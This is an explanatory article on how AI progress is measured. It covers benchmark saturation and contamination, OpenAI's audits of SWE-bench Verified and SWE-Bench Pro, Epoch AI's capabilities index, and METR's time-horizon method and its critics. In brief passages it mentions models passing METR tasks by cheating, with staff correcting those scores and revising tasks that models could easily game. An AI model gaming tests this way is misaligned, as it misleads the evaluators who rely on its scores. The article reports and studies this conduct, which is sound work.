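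Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Sarma and colleagues report that the leading ones often do so within two. Even METR's suite of long tasks was close to saturation by April 2026. When a benchmark is nearly saturated, small details of the test procedure can affect scores more than differences between models do. The Decoder reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, varied between 74% and 80% depending on how the testers set up the software.

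### How common saturation is

The largest systematic count is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who studied 60 text benchmarks. They found most of their candidates in 61 reports by major AI developers and in highly cited papers. For each benchmark they took the five best models, divided the gap between first and fifth place by its standard error to get a ratio R, and computed

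saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than it sounds because it depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. A benchmark with 10,000 questions is then treated as if it had 100, which makes its standard error ten times larger and its top models much more likely to look tied. When they used the actual number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class on the five-class saturation scale.

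The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models stuck at nearly the same score, around 30%, would count as highly saturated even though most of the benchmark remains unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Reaching human level is also different from saturation, since models' scores can continue to diverge above that level.

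About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that also included other properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with larger benchmarks taking longer to saturate. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to conclude much.

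### Contamination and faulty tests

Calling a benchmark saturated assumes that its score was a fair measure on the way up. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, shows two ways this assumption can fail. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model gets the description and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes a set of hidden tests. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept the sound ones.

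Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI examined whether the models or the problems were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

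Most of the faults were in the tests. In one problem, the tests import a function named get_annotation, but the description doesn't give that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed only these problems would score about 84%, so the apparent slowdown at 80.9% came just below that ceiling.

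The second fault was contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

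OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, probably by different amounts for different models. OpenAI concluded that further gains mostly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the score. The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. The audit showed that the ceiling was low, and the questioning showed that models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points that exposure added.

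OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete work could pass, while others required details that a model could only guess or remember. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

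Problems like these are widespread. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* finds that 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed reuse questions from existing benchmarks or exams, which makes contamination more likely. Checking is getting easier, though. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab flagged suspicious questions in nine popular benchmarks using statistics on which models answer which questions correctly. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. OpenAI used AI agents for much of its second audit. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers marked 249 as broken.

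### Charts of successive benchmarks

A popular chart plots successive benchmarks together, each as a line that climbs from the performance of early models to human level. The older lines take many years to reach that level, while the recent ones are almost vertical. The dashboard site Globaia likewise writes that "benchmarks designed to hold for a decade are falling in months".

On every benchmark in the chart, including some whose designers meant them to be very hard, models went from poor performance to the level of the human comparison group. Anyone who had picked one of those benchmarks as a lasting limit of AI was therefore wrong. How impressive each result is depends on who the humans were, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

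The shortening lines do not establish that progress is speeding up. How long a benchmark lasts depends on how far below human level the models start as well as on how fast they improve. Suppose models improve by a steady one logit a year, as in the earlier table, and humans score 88%. A benchmark released when models score 5% lasts five years, and one released when they score 27% lasts three. If designers make each new benchmark a little easier for the models of its time, the lines get shorter even though the rate of progress stays the same.

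Benchmark designers have good reasons to choose tasks only slightly beyond what current models can do. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the scores can't be used to compare them, so few developers will run it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used", and other groups probably want much the same. Designers therefore keep producing tasks that models cannot quite do yet but soon will.

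Designers also need tasks they can grade. Lee notes that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results, and that much human work is not like this. A chart of benchmarks on which AI has reached human level also leaves out those on which it has not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with repeated attempts. The systems struggled, and the chart will include this benchmark only if models start to win.

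Selection cannot explain everything, however. If models had stopped improving in 2021, MMLU would still separate them and nobody would have needed Humanity's Last Exam. Designers have had to keep finding harder tasks, and this rising difficulty points to real progress more than the steepness of the lines does. To measure it, researchers need a common scale for benchmarks of very different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They warn that without one, a quick succession of saturated benchmarks can mislead, because nobody knows how much harder each benchmark was than the last.

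### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Their method comes from item response theory, which testing experts developed to compare students who took different exams. The basic formula is

success = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the test taker, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its slope, which determines how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. In the steady-progress example a was 1. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were a single question and a model's average score as its chance of success.

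On a chart of successive benchmarks, the same AI progress produces a steeper line for a benchmark with a higher slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult on its index but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. If models gain 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

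Overlaps between benchmarks let researchers compare models released years apart. For example, an old model might score 27% on an old benchmark and a new model 73% on a new one. The two models have no test in common, but a third model, released between them, scored 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the third model is three logits better than the old model and three logits worse than the new one, so the new model is six logits better than the old.

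The formula then predicts that the old model would score 0.7% on the new benchmark and the new model 99.3% on the old one. Either benchmark alone would have shown little more than a failure or a near-perfect score. The weak point is the model in the middle, because if it had seen some of the old benchmark's answers in training, its 88% score and the six-logit estimate would both be too high.

Real data provides many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer. They fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or compute.

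The data alone cannot determine the scale. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes leaves every prediction the same, and so does adding a constant to all the abilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and enough to take a model from 50% to 63% on WinoGrande. New benchmarks also became more difficult over the same period. The difficulty estimates for the newest ones are probably too high, because few models had done well on them and scores near zero give little information about the capability needed to score 50%.

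Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of its ability. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other values relative to those two.

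### What a single number loses

A model good at programming and poor with images can get the same ECI as one with the opposite strengths. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis they cite found two main patterns in nearly the same data. The first was general capability, and the second, named "Claudiness", was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

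A single combined score accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. It also closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A highly specialized model can excel in its own field and still get a low general score.

The index also loses information because it uses only a benchmark's average score and ignores which questions a model got right. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight without changing any answers. Ho and colleagues used averages because many developers publish only average scores.

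The index also has the faults of its component benchmarks. Contaminated scores make a model look better than it is, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself, which protects against companies reporting only their best results but not against models being trained on the test. No statistical method can make up for tasks that benchmark designers left out because they were hard to grade.

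### The current trend

Epoch AI last fitted the ECI trend to data from 1 September 2026. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. These are some of the models that set a record for their type:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
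| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The faster reasoning trend also starts higher. In mid-September 2024 it stood at about 137 and the other trend at under 133, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. The change was therefore a jump as well as a steeper slope, and a forecaster who averages over the whole period since 2023 mixes the two.

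The size of the speed-up depends on where the analyst divides the data. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put the break in April 2024, before any reasoning model was on the market, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterward, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average, so their result is weak evidence on its own. Epoch AI's later comparison of several curves on held-out data is better evidence that progress sped up.

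The reasoning trend, extended to early December 2026, gives an ECI of about 169, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175. Globaia's dashboard, which uses Epoch AI's data, now shows the frontier at 174, near the top of that range. The comparison is rough because each new batch of scores changes the whole fit and can shift the values of old models. GPT-4, for example, is at 122 on Globaia's dashboard but 126 in the September data.

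Epoch AI designed the index so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It warns that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the index. Growth of 14 points a year is steady only in the index's units, which Epoch AI derives by fitting an S-curve to models' scores on these benchmarks.

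## The time-horizon chart: how it is built and how far it can be trusted

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR's chart is easier to read because its vertical axis is in minutes and hours of human work. But converting a model's test results into hours takes several steps, and critics have disputed most of them.

### From test results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. In a nine-minute HCAST task, the model has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In another, which takes about an hour, it has to work out from examples how to convert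 data from one format to another, then write a script that does so. The last seven tasks are machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench, which METR counts as eight hours each.

A program scores every attempt, and METR converts the result to a pass or a fail. For tasks scored with a number, such as making software run faster, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

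To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. METR's time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is their average on a logarithmic scale. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

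The models attempt the same tasks inside a scaffold, a program that gives a model tools and lets it act, see the result and act again. Each model made about eight attempts at each task in the original study, and now makes six. METR staff also look for attempts in which a model passed by cheating, and correct the score.

For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

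p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is again the logistic function. This is almost the formula behind the ECI, except that METR uses the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty, whereas Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this choice on the grounds that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. In the original data, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates, though Drew Nguyen and Fithian later found that it predicts difficulty poorly between 2 and 30 minutes.

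For a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the number inside σ by 0.6, which multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

| Human time for the task | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5.9 doublings shorter | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 2.3 doublings shorter | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 1 doubling shorter | 65% |
| 1 hour | – | 50% |
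| 2 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 8 hours | 3 doublings longer | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a success probability of 0.8. σ(x) is 0.8 when x is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, the task has to be 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour, which is 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. In the original study, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

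Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. To get confidence intervals, it uses bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of its task families (groups of similar tasks), tasks and attempts. METR gives tasks from large families less weight so that those families don't dominate the result.

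### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also has in mind tasks whose steps have to happen in order, such as debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A model that solved 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems would not have completed a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could have solved them separately.

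The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks, some of which the model may pass every time and others it may fail every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses a model for one kind of work may therefore find it useless or far more reliable than its horizon suggests.

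METR's human testers had never seen the projects before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original study, adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the work AI can take over. Even if the AI needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complex ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

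### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

The seven-month doubling time comes from the original March 2025 study. In a version that includes OpenAI's o3 model, the doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, while o3's was 110 minutes. The o3 result was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues thought this might mean that progress had sped up since 2024.

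In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and compared the doubling times.

| Models released | First suite | Enlarged suite |
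|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The two long-run figures agree partly because METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused its old estimates for them. Both suites show faster growth in recent years, and the speed-up is larger on the enlarged suite.

Lee points out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. The confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR locates a model's limit between the tasks it can do and those it can't, and the suite had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 couldn't do.

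In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, Ajeya Cotra thought colleagues at METR might struggle to create enough new tasks of the same kind to measure time horizons through the end of the year. Cotra guessed that the true time horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the result still caused excitement on social media, where at least one enthusiast took it as a sign that AI was "taking off". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a one-hour horizon. If the seven-month doubling trend had continued from there, the longest horizon would have been about four hours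 when METR added Mythos Preview.

Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the new November 2026 suite, roughly half the March 2025 figure. The enlarged suite had given 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so the faster growth was already visible before METR changed the tasks again.

### Few long tasks

Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks in the first suite took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. If those 14 were evenly spread, each doubling of task length would contain seven, and passing one more would raise a model's time horizon by about a tenth. A developer could gain much more by training its model on the right few topics. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* misreads the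 objection and says that the test has only 14 samples, when the other 156 tasks also affect the fitted curve.

Goel also thinks that the method produces the straight line almost automatically. METR assumes a logistic curve, adds only models that it expects to advance the frontier, and tests them on the kind of work that developers are trying to improve. Each new model then solves a few more tasks and lands a little higher. This explains why the points rise but not why they rise at a steady rate, because if models had stopped solving new tasks for a year, no choice of curve would have moved the horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replied that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and also produce an exponential trend.

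Kwa concedes that METR's shortage of tasks lasting two hours or more became a problem as models improved, though Kwa thinks the original number was fine for its time. The enlarged suite helped for a while. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the first suite and 2.3 times on the enlarged one.

A handful of tasks can still greatly affect a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the enlarged suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out in a March 2026 analysis, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons moved by only 5–10%. Nearly all of the difference came from the public RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and passed every attempt at one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

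That pattern would fit a model that had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorization. RE-Bench tasks are optimization problems, and Opus 4.6 was particularly good at those in other tests too. The high scores probably reflect real ability, but a suite with fewer such tasks would have given the model a time horizon several hours shorter.

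### The human testers

METR's own figures partly support Witkin's objection to the human testers. Of about 800 attempts, 249 were on tasks that take seconds. The longer tasks got 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded, so the time for any one longer task comes from a few people at most. Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

METR replies that it wanted skilled people with relevant experience and used the same standard throughout. Kwa grants that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. On work like this, a model with a ten-hour horizon measured against contractors might have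 a horizon of half an hour to two hours measured against maintainers.

METR also ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. If five people try a task and only the two fastest finish it, their times make the task look shorter than it is. Kwa defends the choice because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but accepts that counting the failures would increase the measured task lengths. When ErnestScribbler counted them in the November 2026 reanalysis, models' horizons rose by 28–47%, so this choice seems to make METR's method understate what models can do.

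It would be a more troublesome bias if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. Because the newest models' horizons depend on the long tasks, growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

### Estimated times for long tasks

Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times. The rest have estimates, some of which look doubtful. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a contributed task and 10 hours for the hard version.

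METR compared earlier estimates of task length with the times people later achieved. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could plausibly take 3 hours or 48. Measured times are noisy too, with 80% of single attempts within a factor of three.

Random errors like these don't fully cancel out. Some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated their length, and a model that passes them is credited with handling longer tasks than it did. METR found that this made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, when the best models were still some way short of the suite's longest tasks. For Opus 4.6, METR tried to remove the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.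 METR stresses that the method is very uncertain, and it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

Kwa replies that errors in the estimated task lengths hardly affect the doubling time, because the longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If METR has the right times for the shortest tasks but lists the longest at twice their true length, the true range is about 12 doublings, and the true doubling time is about 8% longer than the measured one.

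The reply is less convincing for recent growth, as Kwa acknowledges, citing a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. Human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured, so a consistent error in the estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour on the enlarged suite, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings in 12 months, or one every 3.3 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 6 hours, there were only 2.6 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. This twofold error changes the recent doubling time by almost 40%, compared with 8% for the long-run doubling time.

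### The 50% threshold

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects to the 50% threshold because a model that fails half the time is little use for work where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice. Kwa agrees that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand all shorter tasks to the model.

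METR responds that the stricter threshold shortens the horizons but barely changes how fast they grow. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR does not measure the two horizons separately. It fits one curve with two adjustable numbers, h and β, and reads both horizons from it. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can become shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model has not got worse at any task. This may have happened with Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that the model set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but managed only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. In METR's formula, those figures correspond to a β of about 0.4, which gives a shallower curve than the one in the worked example.

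By early 2026 the 80% figure had also risen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours on METR's 80% chart. The accuracy of such figures is disputed. METR found that reasonable changes to the analysis could double the 80% horizons of recent models, while *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* says those horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

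Horizons at higher thresholds depend even more on the assumed shape of the curve. For the model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a different curve, in which a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, so its chance of success halves with every further hour. That curve gives the same one-hour horizon at 50%, but 19 minutes instead of 12 at 80%, and 52 seconds instead of 18 at 99%.

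Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR's whole enlarged suite contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98% and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Sensitivity to modelling choices

As models neared the limit of what the task suite could measure, METR's results depended more on how it fitted the curve. In March 2026 it corrected a fitting mistake, a penalty on large values of β that made every curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then looked for other fitting choices that might affect the results.

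The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so an occasional failure on one of them counts heavily against the fit and makes the whole curve shallower. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

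METR then tried about ten other curves and fitting methods, some with no fixed shape. It tested each approach by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting each model's performance on it. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best, which suggests that fitting a separate β for each model, as METR does, adds more noise than information. The table shows how several changes affect the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, the model whose estimate changes most.

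| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the March correction) | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10–11 hours |
| Other reasonable curves | as low as about 8 hours |
| Adjustment for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with noise adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

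Every change lowers the estimate, so 12 hours is probably too high for this model on this suite. But all the results are within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and the changes leave out failed human attempts. Including those would raise the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice about the curve.

Two months earlier, Kwa had argued that the error bars reflect real uncertainty and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Kwa could not say whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was three and a half hours or six and a half.

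### Errors of level and errors of slope

If METR's human testers all took twice as long as they should have, every time horizon would be doubled. On a logarithmic axis, the line would sit one doubling too high, with the same slope. Every forecast date would be off by the same amount, one doubling time for each factor of two in the error. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, or less than two years at seven months per doubling.

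An error that is larger for long tasks than for short ones, or for new models than for old ones, changes the slope of the trend line, and the resulting forecast error grows the further the line is extended.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon, because much of the error is shared across models. If the one-hour tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will look longer. The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports them, since doubling times barely changed. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of individual horizons by 14%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between testers could shift the horizons 2.3-fold, but it would affect their level rather than the slope.

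The reanalysis mainly concerns the human times, but changing the tasks does change the slope, at least over short periods. When METR enlarged its suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This steepened the line, shortening the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, a natural result of having no strict rule for choosing them.

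As a partial check, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned, and again found exponential growth. But the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench were estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too short, mainly for the easier problems. That would widen the gap in estimated time between easy and hard tasks and make growth look faster, the kind of slope error that METR's critics worry about.

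Witkin doesn't accept the agreement between benchmarks as independent support. In a comment on Transformer, Witkin points out that many of the benchmarks use similarly unrealistic tasks and guesses at how long humans would take to do them, and that developers aggressively train their models for all of them. Errors with a common cause would not average out. This is a good reason not to treat several charts as separate confirmations, but it doesn't show whether the shared errors would make progress look faster or slower than it is.

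The next table shows how errors in the trend's level and slope affect the date at which models reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The dates are based on the 16 hours that METR reported in May 2026 and on steady exponential growth, although several other curves fit the same data about equally well. The second and third rows show the dates if the 16 hours was wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, and the last row starts instead from the 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

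| Starting point | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12 | 24 |
| 7 hours (measured horizon too long) | 17 | 32 |
| 37 hours (measured horizon too short) | 8 | 15 |
| 4 hours, at 80% reliability | 19 | 38 |

A tenfold increase from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, so the choice between the two rates moves the date by a year. The timing error moves it by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability delays it by 7 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one.

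In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Counting from spring 2026, models would reach it in spring 2028 even at the seven-month doubling rate, slightly before that range begins. If the 16-hour figure was 2.3 times too long, they would reach it at the end of 2028 instead.

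## Why the same models look exponential on one chart and linear on another

METR's time horizons double every few months, while the best score on the ECI rises by about 14 points a year. The two charts cover largely the same frontier models over the same years, but on linear axes the first curves upward and the second is a straight line.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon | Doublings above GPT-4 |
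|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | about 1 hour | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 4 hours 53 minutes | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 7.5 |

The time horizon grew by more hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than in all the earlier progress put together, but that step is small when measured in doublings. The ECI rises by roughly four points with each doubling, so it is close to a logarithmic measure of the time horizon.

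METR and Epoch AI use almost the same formula to estimate a model's ability. METR measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so each model's ability is also the logarithm of a time. METR converts this back into minutes for its chart, while Epoch AI plots the ability itself.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds the same relationship in METR's raw results. The share of METR's tasks that the best models pass has risen at a roughly constant rate, which became faster in 2024. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The tasks are spread fairly evenly across the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them, so each doubling brings a similar number of tasks within reach.

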